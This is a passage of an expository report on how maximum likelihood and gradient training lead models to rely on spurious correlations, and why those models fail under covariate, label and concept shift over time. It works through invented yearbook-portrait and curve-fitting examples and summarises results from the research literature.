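# Spurious correlations learned by maximum likelihood training, and why they fail when data change over time

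## Maximum likelihood, spurious correlation and change over time

Machine-learning models predict outcomes from regularities in past data, and some of those regularities don't last beyond the period the data come from. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) studies how models perform as data change over time, using a model that learns to tell boys from girls in American high-school yearbook photographs from before 1970. The model does well on pre-1970 portraits that it never saw in training, but badly on portraits from later decades.

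Hairstyle is a plausible spurious cue. *A Century of Portraits* (Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues, 2015) traces girls' hair from the finger waves of the 1930s through pin curls and the "winged" flip to the long hair, Afros and bouffants of the 1970s. A model that identified girls by their pin curls would have had a good cue for two decades and then lost it. It is less certain that real models do this. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 21 models but did not isolate the cue. In its map of which pixels most affected the output of a convolutional network (a standard type of image model), the most influential pixels were at the eyes. The hairstyle explanation is therefore an inference, but it is a useful example for defining terms.

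### Maximum likelihood and log loss

Write x for the input (the photograph) and y for the outcome (boy or girl). A model with parameters θ gives each possible outcome a probability p_θ(y | x). Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters under which the training data are most probable. For n independent examples, the probability of all the outcomes together is a product, and so

> θ̂ = argmax_θ ∏ᵢ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) = argmax_θ Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)
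>
> = argmin_θ −(1/n) Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

Taking the logarithm doesn't change which θ is best, because the logarithm is an increasing function. Dividing by n doesn't change it either, and flipping the sign turns the maximization into a minimization. The quantity inside the last average is the log loss, or cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. The loss is 0.105 nats if the model gave the actual outcome a probability of 90%, 0.693 if it gave 50%, and 4.605 if it gave 1%. The loss has no upper limit, so confident mistakes are penalized very heavily.

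Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) generalises maximum likelihood to any loss. It chooses the parameters that minimise the average loss over the pooled training examples. With log loss, ERM and maximum likelihood are the same procedure. Holzinger and Colletti train their portrait classifiers this way, using two-class cross-entropy.

*A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) points out that the simplest maximum likelihood model is a table of frequencies. Suppose 100 training portraits show curled hair and 90 of them are of girls (the numbers are invented). A model that uses only the curls gets its lowest average loss on those portraits, 0.325 nats, by giving "girl" a probability of 90%. The loss would be 0.693 nats at 50% and 0.470 at 99%. The calculation doesn't depend on why the girls curled their hair or whether girls would keep doing so.

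### One distribution, past and future

This use of past data assumes that the examples are independent, which allows the product in the first line above. It also assumes that they all come from a single distribution, and that the same distribution will generate the examples the model is given later.

Neither holds exactly. In Cho's example of a stock-price model, someone trades on each prediction, and the result of the trade influences which stock the model is given next. A fixed camera that identifies birds in a forest comes much closer, at least for a while, since one bird gives little information about the next. But even there, a rare sighting may attract poachers, who change the bird population over a longer period.

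Let P be the distribution of the training period and Q that of a later period. The assumption about the future is that Q = P. P is usually a mixture. Yao and colleagues give each time t its own distribution P_t and write the training distribution as a weighted sum of these. An environment is a part of the data with its own distribution, such as a year, a hospital or a region. Pooling environments for ERM discards which environment each example came from.

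Developers normally check a model on held-out data, examples they kept back from training. If those examples come from the same years as the training data, the check measures only in-period performance, and the result can be excellent without showing how the model will perform on Q. Measuring later-period performance requires data from after the training period. Yao and colleagues describe a model that estimated flu incidence from internet search queries. It performed remarkably well in 2008 but predicted double the true incidence in 2013.

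### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes factors in two ways,

> P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y),

and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

- Covariate shift: P(X) ≠ Q(X), while P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X). A model that learned from younger patients meets an older population.
- Label shift: P(Y) ≠ Q(Y), while P(X | Y) = Q(X | Y). COVID-19 is much rarer in the winter of 2024 than in the winter of 2021, but infected people cough as before.
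- Concept shift: P(Y | X) ≠ Q(Y | X). A revised treatment protocol changes which patients recover.

The COVID-19 example is Cho's, and the other two follow *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026).

Published definitions of covariate shift and concept shift differ. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found some definitions that required P(Y | X) to stay fixed under covariate shift and another that required it to change. For problems where the inputs cause the outcome, their own definition of concept shift requires P(X) to stay fixed. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, also defines concept shift with P(X) fixed. In this report, concept shift means any change in P(Y | X), whether or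 not P(X) also changes. Real shifts seldom change only one of the two, and Butler and colleagues consider joint changes more common than not in healthcare.

*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) considers changes in the joint distribution where the ratio of the later density to the training density is a function of the input times a function of the outcome, Q(x, y) / P(x, y) = h(x) g(y). Setting g = 1 gives covariate shift and setting h = 1 gives label shift. Any sequence of these two shifts also has this form.

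Under the broad definition, label shift usually causes concept shift too. Suppose 80% of infected people cough and 10% of everyone else does (again, invented numbers). If 20% of the people tested are infected, someone who coughs has a 67% chance of being infected. If only 2% are infected, the chance is 14%. The disease causes coughs as often as before, but a model from the first winter now badly overstates the risk. Cho describes a fairly easy way to correct this kind of error, which is to estimate the new infection rate from surveys or rapid tests and substitute it for the old rate inside the model. This doesn't require new pairs of symptoms and diagnoses.

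Other errors are harder to fix, and a drop in performance on later data is not enough to identify the cause. The model may have relied on a correlation that did not last, as with the pin curls, or the thing it predicts may have changed. When doctors moved from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria, the diagnosis came to depend on signs of organ dysfunction instead of signs of inflammation, so the same patient record could receive a different label. A model can also fail on kinds of input that its training data hardly contained, such as a hairstyle that nobody wore before 1970.

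A model can make errors on unfamiliar inputs even if no relation has changed. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) explains that fitting a finite sample may favour a simple function that matches the data where training inputs were plentiful but can be wrong where the new inputs lie. So P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X) does not guarantee that a model has learned P(Y | X) for all the inputs it will receive.

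The type of shift also depends on which inputs the probability is conditioned on. People can probably still tell a boy from a girl in a whole portrait from any decade. If so, P(Y | whole image) has hardly changed, even though P(Y | pin curls) has changed a good deal. The same change of fashion would then be a covariate shift for a model that uses the whole image properly and a concept shift for one that uses only the hair. When a model fails because it relied on a short-lived correlation, the photograph still contains the information needed for a correct answer, which distinguishes this failure from one caused by a real change in what is being predicted.

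### Three senses of "spurious"

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, whether it arises by coincidence or through a third variable. Bell and Wang (2026) start from this definition in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, but find that very few of the machine-learning papers they surveyed used a formal causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was not one a human would have used, or did harm. To discuss how models perform over time, we only need to distinguish three meanings.

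A correlation can be spurious because it arose by chance in the sample. In one of Bell and Wang's illustrations, the phase of the moon appears to correlate with air quality, but the pattern disappears in a new sample. Ordinary held-out data exposes such correlations because they do not recur even in new data from the same period.

"Spurious" can also describe a real association with no causal link behind it. Schölkopf and colleagues use the correlation between storks and human births as an example. The number of storks may help to predict the birth rate, but bringing in more storks would not raise it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) uses the word in this sense, for a statistical but non-causal connection between a feature and the task. Its analysis implies that learning such correlations can improve performance on data from the training distribution. Testing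 on more held-out data from the same period would therefore confirm the correlations without revealing that they are not causal.

In the third sense, a spurious correlation is one that does not persist. Cho's example is a bird detector for forest photographs. A bird that sits still long enough for a good picture is usually on a branch, so a branch near the bottom of the frame predicts a bird. Indoors, where birds sit in cages, a branch no longer helps to detect them. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalizes this by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. Only the core part has the same distribution given the outcome in both training and test data.

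A correlation can be spurious in either the second or the third sense without being spurious in the other, though the two senses are easily confused. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, since both depend on the phase of the moon, but the association is stable, so someone could sensibly use one to predict the other. A more practical example is a symptom, which does not cause the disease but can predict it as long as the disease presents in the same way and stays about as common.

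Causal relationships can also change over time. The severity of an infection influences whether the patient survives, and a new treatment can weaken this link while leaving it causal. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) describes a related change called manifestation shift, in which a disease begins to alter the body differently. The disease still causes what the scan shows, but a model that learned to recognise the old appearance will make mistakes.

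From here on, this report uses "spurious correlation" in the third sense. A stable feature is an input whose relation to the outcome stays the same across the periods under consideration. An unstable feature, or shortcut, predicts the outcome in the training period, but its relation to the outcome later changes. A spurious correlation is the association between an unstable feature and the outcome. Cho also treats the correlations that persist as the causal ones. This report does not define them that way, because it would then be impossible to test whether causal relations are the stable ones.

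Here, "stays the same" means that the probability of the outcome given the feature doesn't change, because that is the probability a maximum likelihood model estimates. This is stricter than requiring the feature and the outcome to still go together. In the yearbooks, Ginosar and colleagues found that girls smiled more than boys throughout the century, but that everyone's smiles grew. A fairly slight smile that pointed to a girl in the early decades may therefore point to a boy in the later ones. *Large Learning Rates* uses a slightly different test, which looks at the probability of the feature given the outcome. In the COVID-19 example, the probability of a cough given infection stays the same, but the probability of infection given a cough changes with the infection rate, unless someone corrects for the new rate.

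Stability also depends on the span of time considered. The men's suit stayed the default in yearbook portraits throughout the 20th century, so it is a stable feature for a model of that century, but it may not be one in the next. An unstable feature can still be useful while its correlation holds. Cho is happy to use the branch to find a half-hidden bird, as long as the picture comes from a forest.

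### Causes, effects and hidden confounders

Describing where a correlation comes from takes a few terms from causal analysis, which represents variables as points and direct influences as arrows. Butler and colleagues use lung cancer as their example. In words, the diagram is:

> smoking → lung cancer → weight loss
>
> smoking ← age, occupational hazards, socio-economic status → lung cancer

The outcome to predict is lung cancer. Smoking is a causal parent, a variable that directly influences the outcome. Whether an influence is direct depends on which variables the diagram includes. If the diagram also included the damage that smoke does to lung tissue, as a step between smoking and cancer, smoking would be an indirect cause. Weight loss is an anticausal feature, an input that is an effect of the outcome.

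Anticausal features are common in machine learning. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image from which a model must recover the 7. The portraits are arguably similar, because a student's sex influences their hairstyle according to the fashions of the decade.

Age, occupational hazards and socio-economic status are confounders, because they influence both smoking and cancer. A confounder missing from the records is called a hidden confounder. Suppose the records omit occupational hazards, and smokers gradually leave hazardous jobs. Smoking would do the same harm to each worker as before, but the rate of cancer among smokers, P(cancer | smoking), would fall. In the observed data this is a concept shift, although none of the causal mechanisms in the diagram has changed.

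The anticausal feature, weight loss, can fail for a different reason. When Butler and colleagues wrote, screening covered people aged 55 to 74 who had ever smoked, and other patients got a test only if they went to a doctor with symptoms. If a health service widened the criteria, it would find some cancers earlier, before patients had lost much weight. The correlation between weight loss and diagnosis would then change, even though the biology of the disease stayed the same.

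A change in P(Y | X) can therefore come from a changed mechanism, from a hidden confounder, or from a change in which people enter the data. Butler and colleagues stress that these look alike statistically but need different remedies. The training data also don't show which of two variables causes the other because, as Cho notes, Bayes' rule lets one reverse the arrow between them without altering their joint distribution. Log loss depends only on the predicted probabilities, so a cause and a symptom that predict the outcome equally well in the training period get the same score.

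## What the best-fitting model learns with unlimited data

A model with unlimited training data and the best possible parameters will still rely on a cue that doesn't last, as long as the cue adds some information about the outcome during the training period. Models can also rely on such cues because the optimiser stopped at poor parameters or the sample was too small to separate good cues from bad ones.

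### The likelihood optimum

As the number of training examples grows, the average log loss approaches its expected value under the training distribution P. For a model that gives outcome y the probability p(y | x), this expected value splits into two parts:

> E_P[−log p(Y | X)] = H_P(Y | X) + E_P[ D( P(· | X) ‖ p(· | X) ) ].

To get the split, write −log p as −log P + log(P/p) and average each piece. The first piece, H_P(Y | X) = E_P[−log P(Y | X)], is the conditional entropy. It measures the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the input and all the true probabilities, and no choice of parameters affects it. The second piece is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the training inputs. For a single input it is

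> D(P ‖ p) = Σ_y P(y) log [ P(y) / p(y) ].

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) prove this from the curvature of the logarithm, which implies that the average of log(p/P) cannot exceed the logarithm of the average of p/P. The latter is at most log 1 = 0. So the expected loss is smallest when p(y | x) = P(y | x) for every input that occurs in the training period. If the model is flexible enough to represent that conditional distribution, maximum likelihood will find it with unlimited data.

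P(y | x) conditions on the whole input. Suppose the input has two parts, a stable feature s and a shortcut u. The best model that uses only s has loss H_P(Y | S), and the best model that uses both has loss H_P(Y | S, U). The difference between the two is the conditional mutual information I(Y; U | S). It is zero if u carries no information about y beyond what s already provides, and positive otherwise. The likelihood optimum therefore uses every input that adds information in the training period, however short-lived the reason for it. (If the stable feature already determines the outcome, the shortcut adds nothing, and a model that relies on it anyway needs a different explanation, to do with gradient training.)

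The same decomposition works for a later period with distribution Q. A model that has learned P(y | x) exactly will have the loss

> E_Q[−log P(Y | X)] = H_Q(Y | X) + E_Q[ D( Q(· | X) ‖ P(· | X) ) ].

The entropy is the expected loss in the later period for a forecaster who knew that period's true probabilities. The divergence is the extra loss from using the old probabilities. Later data can be harder to predict because outcomes have become noisier, which raises the entropy, or because the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, which raises the divergence.

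### A stable feature and a stronger shortcut

Suppose a model has to tell girls from boys by two features of a yearbook portrait, the clothing and the hairstyle. Half the portraits show girls. In the training period the clothing points to the right answer in 75% of portraits and the hairstyle in 90%, and the two are independent given the student's sex. Clothing will still be right 75% of the time in later decades, but the hairstyle won't keep its 90%. (All these numbers are invented.)

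Let y = +1 for a girl and −1 for a boy, and let s and u be +1 or −1 according to what the clothing and the hairstyle suggest. Girls wear girlish clothing three times as often as boys do (75% against 25%), so by Bayes' rule seeing it multiplies the odds of "girl" by 3. A girlish hairstyle multiplies them by 9 (90% against 10%). The prior odds are even, so the optimal log-odds are

log [ P(y = +1 | s, u) / P(y = −1 | s, u) ] = s log 3 + u log 9.

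Log 9 is twice log 3, so when the two features disagree, the model follows the hairstyle, at odds of 3 to 1. When they agree, the odds are 27 to 1 and the model's probability is 96.4%. The table shows the four cases, first for the training period and then for a later one in which fashion has reversed and the hairstyle is right only 10% of the time.

| Which features are right | Share of training portraits | Share of later portraits | Probability given to the actual outcome | Loss (nats) |
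|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 67.5% | 7.5% | 96.4% | 0.036 |
| Clothing only | 7.5% | 67.5% | 25% | 1.386 |
| Hairstyle only | 22.5% | 2.5% | 75% | 0.288 |
| Neither | 2.5% | 22.5% | 3.6% | 3.332 |

Weighting the losses by the training shares gives an average of 0.277 nats per portrait for the model that uses both features. A model that uses only the clothing has an average loss of 0.562 nats, a difference of 0.286 before rounding. Maximum likelihood therefore strongly favors the model that uses both features. With 1,000 portraits, the training outcomes are about 10¹²⁴ times as probable under that model.

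The full model is 90% accurate in the training period, the same as a model that uses only hairstyle. Adding clothing changes only the model's confidence, which lowers the loss from 0.325 nats to 0.277. A developer could therefore confirm that the model uses clothing, the stable feature, and that clothing improves the fit, even though hairstyle, the shortcut, still determines every answer.

In the later period, the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 10% and its loss rises to 1.695 nats, while the clothing-only model still has an accuracy of 75% and a loss of 0.562 nats. The later portraits are no harder to classify than the earlier ones, because a cue that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time if the model reverses it. The entropy is 0.277 nats in both periods, and the other 1.419 nats of the later loss are divergence.

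### How much the shortcut has to weaken

A complete reversal is an extreme case, and hairstyles probably never did anything of the sort. But the full model loses its advantage long before that. If the hairstyle is right in a share q of later portraits, the full model's loss is

> L(q) = 1.873 − 1.774 q,

so each percentage point of lost agreement costs about 0.018 nats. The loss equals the clothing-only model's 0.562 when q is about 74%. On accuracy the crossing point is 75%, since the full model is right exactly when the hairstyle is. A fall from 90% to 74% is a modest change in fashion, and it wipes out the whole benefit of having used the shortcut.

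At the crossing point the hairstyle is still a useful cue. A model with up-to-date probabilities for both features would have a loss of 0.472 nats, well below 0.562. The old model does worse because it still gives the hairstyle the weight that was right for the earlier period, which makes its predictions too confident. This overconfidence can grow as training continues. If q falls below about 67%, the old model's loss exceeds the 0.693 nats of a model that always predicts 50%, even though about two thirds of the old model's answers are right.

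The loss is linear in q, so a developer who is unsure about the future only needs the expected value of q to compare the models. Suppose the hairstyle will either keep its 90% or reverse completely to 10%. The two models have the same expected loss if the chance of reversal is about one in five. Above that, the model without the hairstyle has the lower expected loss. If the cue never varied during the training period, the training data contain no information about this chance, so the developer has to estimate it from something else.

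### More data, and different data

Collecting more portraits from the same decades would not solve the problem, because a larger sample brings the estimated weights closer to log 3 and log 9, and the later accuracy closer to 10%. A better optimiser would not help either, because a logistic regression with two weights can represent the optimal log-odds exactly, and its loss has a single minimum that any competent optimiser will find.

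*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) reports a simulation with nearly the same structure, and its results match this arithmetic. The stable feature matched the label 75% of the time, and the unstable one matched it 95% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other. If the two environments are the same size, the pooled figure for the unstable feature is 82.5%, which gives odds of about 4.7 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 for the stable feature. The optimal model should therefore follow the unstable feature whenever the two conflict, and its accuracy should fall to 10% in a test environment where that feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Small networks trained by ERM averaged 9.9% accuracy there over 100 runs.

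In the same simulation, networks trained by invariant risk minimization averaged 74.9%. This method looks for features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every training environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced it with a similar test called Colored MNIST, in which a model sorts handwritten digits into two classes. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that a model using only shape could be right at most 75% of the time, and then coloured the digits so that colour predicted the label better than shape did. The ERM model was highly accurate on the training environments but fell below chance when the colours changed.

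Researchers designed these tests to make ERM fail, so the results confirm the mechanism but don't show how often it matters. On Camelyon17, a medical image dataset, Eastwood and colleagues found that all the methods they compared performed about equally well when properly tuned.

Some error after a concept shift is unavoidable for any model that fits the training period closely. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, put a number on this. They measure a model's error by the divergence alone, leaving out the entropy. Let T record whether an example comes from the training period or the later one, and let α be the smaller of the two periods' shares of all examples. Then for any model,

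> training error + later error ≥ I(Y; T | X) / (1 − α).

The quantity on the right measures concept shift and is zero when P(y | x) = Q(y | x). A flexible maximum likelihood model reduces the training error to zero, so its error in the later period must be at least as large as the bound. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) extends the underlying measure from two periods to any number of environments.

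In the yearbook example, with the two periods equally common and a full reversal of fashion, the bound is 0.572 nats. The clothing-only model meets it exactly, with an error of 0.286 in each period. The maximum likelihood model has no error in the first period and 1.419 in the second. The clothing-only model must give up some accuracy on the old data because, as Federici and colleagues show, lowering the later error requires discarding some information that was predictive in training. But discarding the wrong information can increase the later loss. A model that dropped the clothing and kept the hairstyle would have a later loss of 2.083 nats, compared with 1.695 for the model that kept both.

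Training data in which the cue has already changed would help. If the training set contained both periods in equal numbers, the hairstyle would be right half the time overall, and the best-fitting model would not use it. This is still ordinary maximum likelihood, applied to a different distribution. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Training Deep Networks*, extend this idea by replacing the observed distribution with an estimate of the one that a randomised experiment would produce, assuming the data contain every confounder. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, their method improved accuracy on a difficult outside dataset by a relative 2.9%.

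Later data without labels can also be enough, if the developer knows which feature is stable. In the later yearbooks, clothing would suggest "girl" in only 30% of the portraits with a girlish hairstyle. Clothing is right 75% of the time, so if a share r of those portraits really show girls,

> 0.75 r + 0.25 (1 − r) = 0.30,

and therefore r = 0.10. The developer has recovered the new meaning of the hairstyle without a single new label, and can reverse its weight in the model. Eastwood and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two classes. It requires that the features be independent given the outcome and that the stable feature predict the outcome at least slightly better than chance. In their simulation, the method reached 89.2%, close to the 90% that is possible there. Everything depends on identifying the stable feature first, and unlabelled later data cannot settle that.

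### When only the inputs change

In the yearbook example, P(y | s, u) changed. Under pure covariate shift it stays the same, so the divergence term in the later loss is zero provided the model has learned P(y | x) for the later inputs. The model may not have learned it if its equations are too simple to represent P(y | x) or if the training data never included such inputs.

A model family that doesn't contain the true distribution is misspecified. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, gave conditions under which maximum likelihood still settles on a definite answer as the sample grows. The answer is the member of the family with the smallest divergence from the truth. For a model of y given x, the parameters approach

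> θ* = argmin_θ E_P[ D( P(· | X) ‖ p_θ(· | X) ) ].

Maximum likelihood minimizes the average divergence over the training inputs. If the model family contains the true distribution of y given x, the averaging doesn't matter, because a single θ makes the divergence zero at every x. If it doesn't, the model must be wrong for some inputs, and maximum likelihood puts the errors where training inputs were rare. If those inputs later become common, the loss rises even though the relation between x and y hasn't changed.

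Fitting a straight line to a curve shows how large the effect can be. Let y = x², with training inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. Least squares, which is maximum likelihood for normally distributed errors of constant size, gives

> slope = Cov(x, x²) / Var(x) = (1/12) / (1/12) = 1,
>
> intercept = E[x²] − E[x] = 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6.

The mean squared error on this interval is 1/180, or 0.0056, which most people would consider an excellent fit. If the later inputs lie between 1 and 2, the same line has an error of 241/180, or 1.339, which is 241 times as large, even though y = x² still holds. Training on more data from the first interval would only bring the estimated slope closer to 1.

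Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed a correction. It multiplies each training example's log-likelihood by a weight, and for large samples from a misspecified model the best weight is the density ratio

> w(x) = Q(x) / P(x).

Averaging w(x) times the loss over the earlier distribution P equals averaging the unweighted loss over the later distribution Q. Weighted training therefore optimizes the model for the later inputs, even though all the labels come from the earlier period.

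The ratio doesn't help if the later inputs never occurred in training, as with the two separate intervals. Suppose instead that 10% of the training inputs lie between 1 and 2, as all the later ones do. Unweighted least squares gives a line with a mean squared error of 0.285 on the later inputs. With weighting, the training examples between 1 and 2 get a weight of 10, and the rest get 0. The weighted fit has a slope of 3 and an intercept of −13/6, and its error is back to 0.0056. But the weighting discards nine tenths of the data, which would make the estimates much less precise if the measurements were noisy.

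Because of this drawback, weighting does not always help. Shimodaira found that ordinary maximum likelihood, which weights every example equally, is the best choice in large samples when the model family contains the truth. For moderate samples, the best weights lie between equal weights and the full density ratio, and he proposed a criterion for choosing them.

Weighting doesn't help with the yearbooks either. It corrects for changes in how often each input appears, but the model fails here because the relationship between inputs and labels changed. After the reversal, the share of portraits in which clothing and hairstyle conflict rises from 30% to 70%, so the density ratio would give those portraits more weight. But the optimal model already matches P(y | s, u) for every combination of the two features. Reweighting the combinations doesn't change those probabilities, so the accuracy stays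 at 10%.

### When maximum likelihood is the best method

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a much stronger result in favour of plain maximum likelihood. Shimodaira had compared it only with weighted versions of maximum likelihood, in the limit of unlimited data. Ge and colleagues show that it is minimax optimal for finite samples, up to a constant factor, meaning that no other method that learns from the same training data can guarantee a much lower loss in the worst case over the possible true parameters.

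Their theorem concerns the excess risk, which is the model's later loss minus that of the best model in the family. With n training examples and d parameters, it is at most, with high probability,

> c · Tr( I_Q I_P⁻¹ ) · log(d/δ) / n,

where c is a constant and the bound may fail with a probability of up to 2δ. I_P and I_Q are Fisher information matrices for the training and later inputs. Fisher information measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves around the true parameters. The inverse I_P⁻¹ describes how imprecise the estimates from the training data are, and I_Q describes how much each imprecision costs on later inputs. The trace, Tr, adds up the diagonal of their product. A matching lower bound of the same form, Tr(I_Q I_P⁻¹) / 50n, applies to any algorithm.

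If the model has a quadratic term, its family contains the earlier curve, y = x². With noisy measurements, the trace is 3, the number of parameters, if later inputs stay between 0 and 1. If they move to between 1 and 2, the trace is 255, so the developer would need about 85 times as many training examples for the same precision. The error would still go to zero as the number of examples grew, whereas the straight line's error on the second interval would approach 1.339.

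The proof rests on several premises:

- The conditional distribution P(y | x) is the same in both periods.
- The model family contains that distribution.
- The likelihood is well behaved. Among other things, its third derivatives are bounded, the training loss has a unique minimum, and the Fisher information matrices are invertible.
- The sample is larger than a threshold that grows with the number of parameters and the size of the shift.

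Unlike weighting, plain maximum likelihood needs neither a bounded density ratio nor data from the later period. For misspecified models, however, Ge and colleagues show that plain maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer where the weighted version converges to the right one, and that the weighted version is minimax optimal in some constructed cases.

This theorem is consistent with the yearbook example. The two-weight logistic regression contains P(y | s, u), so the second premise holds, but the reversal of fashion violates the first. The theorem's practical value depends on how often both premises hold. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to come close to containing the truth. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, reply that real settings are rarely well-specified, because hidden confounders change between environments.

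The two sides partly assume different things. A shift in a hidden confounder can change P(y | x), as when smokers leave hazardous jobs. A larger model doesn't help in that case, because it just learns the old conditional distribution more accurately. It does help when the error comes from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship.

The argument from expressiveness seems a bit hasty, even on its own terms. A large neural network has many parameter settings that produce the same predictions, so its training loss doesn't have a unique minimum and its Fisher information is generally not invertible. Ge and colleagues show that a similar bound holds for phase retrieval, a model with two equally good solutions, but they leave the general case open. They also cite work on a flexible nonparametric family of models in which maximum likelihood is provably suboptimal under covariate shift. The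 theorem is best read as applying to models with a fixed number of parameters and plenty of data.

### Shortcuts from missing combinations

Covariate shift can also create unstable features by itself, as in the case of the pin curls. For a stable feature s and another feature u,

> P(y | u) = Σ_s P(y | s, u) P(s | u).

If s and u start to occur together more or less often, P(s | u) changes, and P(y | u) can change with it even though P(y | s, u) does not. For example, suppose a classifier distinguishes cows from camels, and the animal's shape alone determines the answer. If farmers start keeping more camels on grass, a green background becomes a weaker sign of a cow.

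Whether maximum likelihood training learns to use the background depends on the training pictures. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) compares the training distribution with an ideal one, which contains every combination of outcome and background in equal proportions. It calls features robust if they are a minimal sufficient statistic for the outcome under the ideal distribution, meaning that they capture all the information about the outcome and nothing superfluous. A learned feature is spurious if the robust features don't fully determine it. For example, the background is spurious because a cow's shape doesn't determine what the cow is standing on.

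If the training distribution differs from the ideal one only in its inputs, and the training data cover every input that is possible under the ideal distribution, then the features that are minimal and sufficient in training are provably also the robust ones. For example, cows on sand can be rare in the training data as long as they occur, because with unlimited data even a rare combination determines P(y | x) at that input.

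If cows on sand never occur in training, the guarantee no longer holds. Shape and background are then interchangeable on the training pictures, so a model that uses either gets the same likelihood. The log loss has no term for the missing pictures, so it doesn't favour the right answer on them. Federici and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their own framework, where there is no guarantee for inputs with zero probability in training without some other assumption.

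Zhou and colleagues demonstrated two versions of this failure with artificial sequences. Each sequence consisted of three to six chunks of letters, with a number before and after each chunk. Each chunk added to a total the number after it minus the number before it, or zero if the difference was negative. A small recurrent network had to give the last digit of the total. The rule was the same in training and testing, so P(y | x) did not change.

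In one experiment, the last chunk of every training sequence had a larger second number, so the "otherwise zero" part of the rule never applied there. The model could have carried that part over from the other chunks, where it did apply. Its accuracy was 99.93% on test sequences like those in training but 14.68% on sequences whose last chunk broke the pattern, so it had missed part of the stable rule.

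In the other experiment, every training sequence contained a specially marked chunk whose own difference equalled the answer, so the full rule and the shortcut both fitted the training data perfectly. Accuracy was 100% with the marked chunk present and 10.26% without it, about what guessing among ten digits would give. The training loss didn't penalize the shortcut, but likelihood can't explain why the network learned it instead of the full rule, which would have scored just as well.

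The guarantee for complete coverage also assumes unlimited data, but a real dataset can include every combination and still have very few examples of some. Zhou and colleagues trained an image model to classify celebrities' hair as blond or dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs, less than 1%, showed blond men. The ERM model classified 95.9% of test photographs correctly overall, but only 40.1% in the worst of the four groups formed by hair colour and gender. Resampling the training data so that the four groups appeared equally often raised accuracy in the worst group to 86.8% and lowered overall accuracy to 92.7%. The original photographs contained enough information for much better predictions on the worst group, but such a small group contributes very little to an average loss.

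## Why gradient training prefers shortcuts when a stable feature would do

The hair colour in a photograph determines whether the person is labelled blond. Once hair colour (S) is known, gender (U) adds no information about the label (Y), so I(Y; U | S) is zero and the maximum-likelihood solution does not use gender. Yet Zhou and colleagues' hair-colour classifier misclassified most of the photographs in its worst group. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call such problems perception tasks and try to explain why models trained on log loss use the shortcut anyway.

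Part of the reason is that the training loss doesn't determine a single model. If a linear model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all its weights brings the loss closer to zero, though never to zero itself. The same is true of any other weights that separate the classes, including weights that rely on the shortcut, so the choice between them depends on the optimiser.

### Margins and the size of the weights

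With labels y = ±1 and a model output f(x), the margin of an example is y f(x), which is positive when the model is right. The log loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which is 0.0067 nats at a margin of 5 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins therefore account for almost all the remaining loss, so gradient descent mainly reduces the loss on those examples.

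Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 where this leads for linear models on separable data. The direction of the weights converges to the max-margin solution, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given size. An equivalent definition is

> minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ (w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

*Position* (2026) summarises this result and its extension by Lyu and Li (2020) to deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by a positive constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant.

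If one feature takes values ten times as large as another, it can produce the same margin with a tenth of the weight, which adds a hundredth as much to ‖w‖². A feature's scale is one measure of what the literature calls feature strength. The max-margin solution favours strong features, whether or not they are stable.

### A perfect feature that training passes over

Puli and colleagues built a small dataset to isolate the effect. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shortcut z agrees with it 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in testing. The input has 300 dimensions:

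> x = (10z, y, δ), where δ holds 298 independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

The second coordinate is the label itself, so a weight of 1 on it and 0 on every other coordinate gives every example a margin of exactly 1. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% accuracy on them, with a loss of around 10⁻⁹, but its test accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the data.

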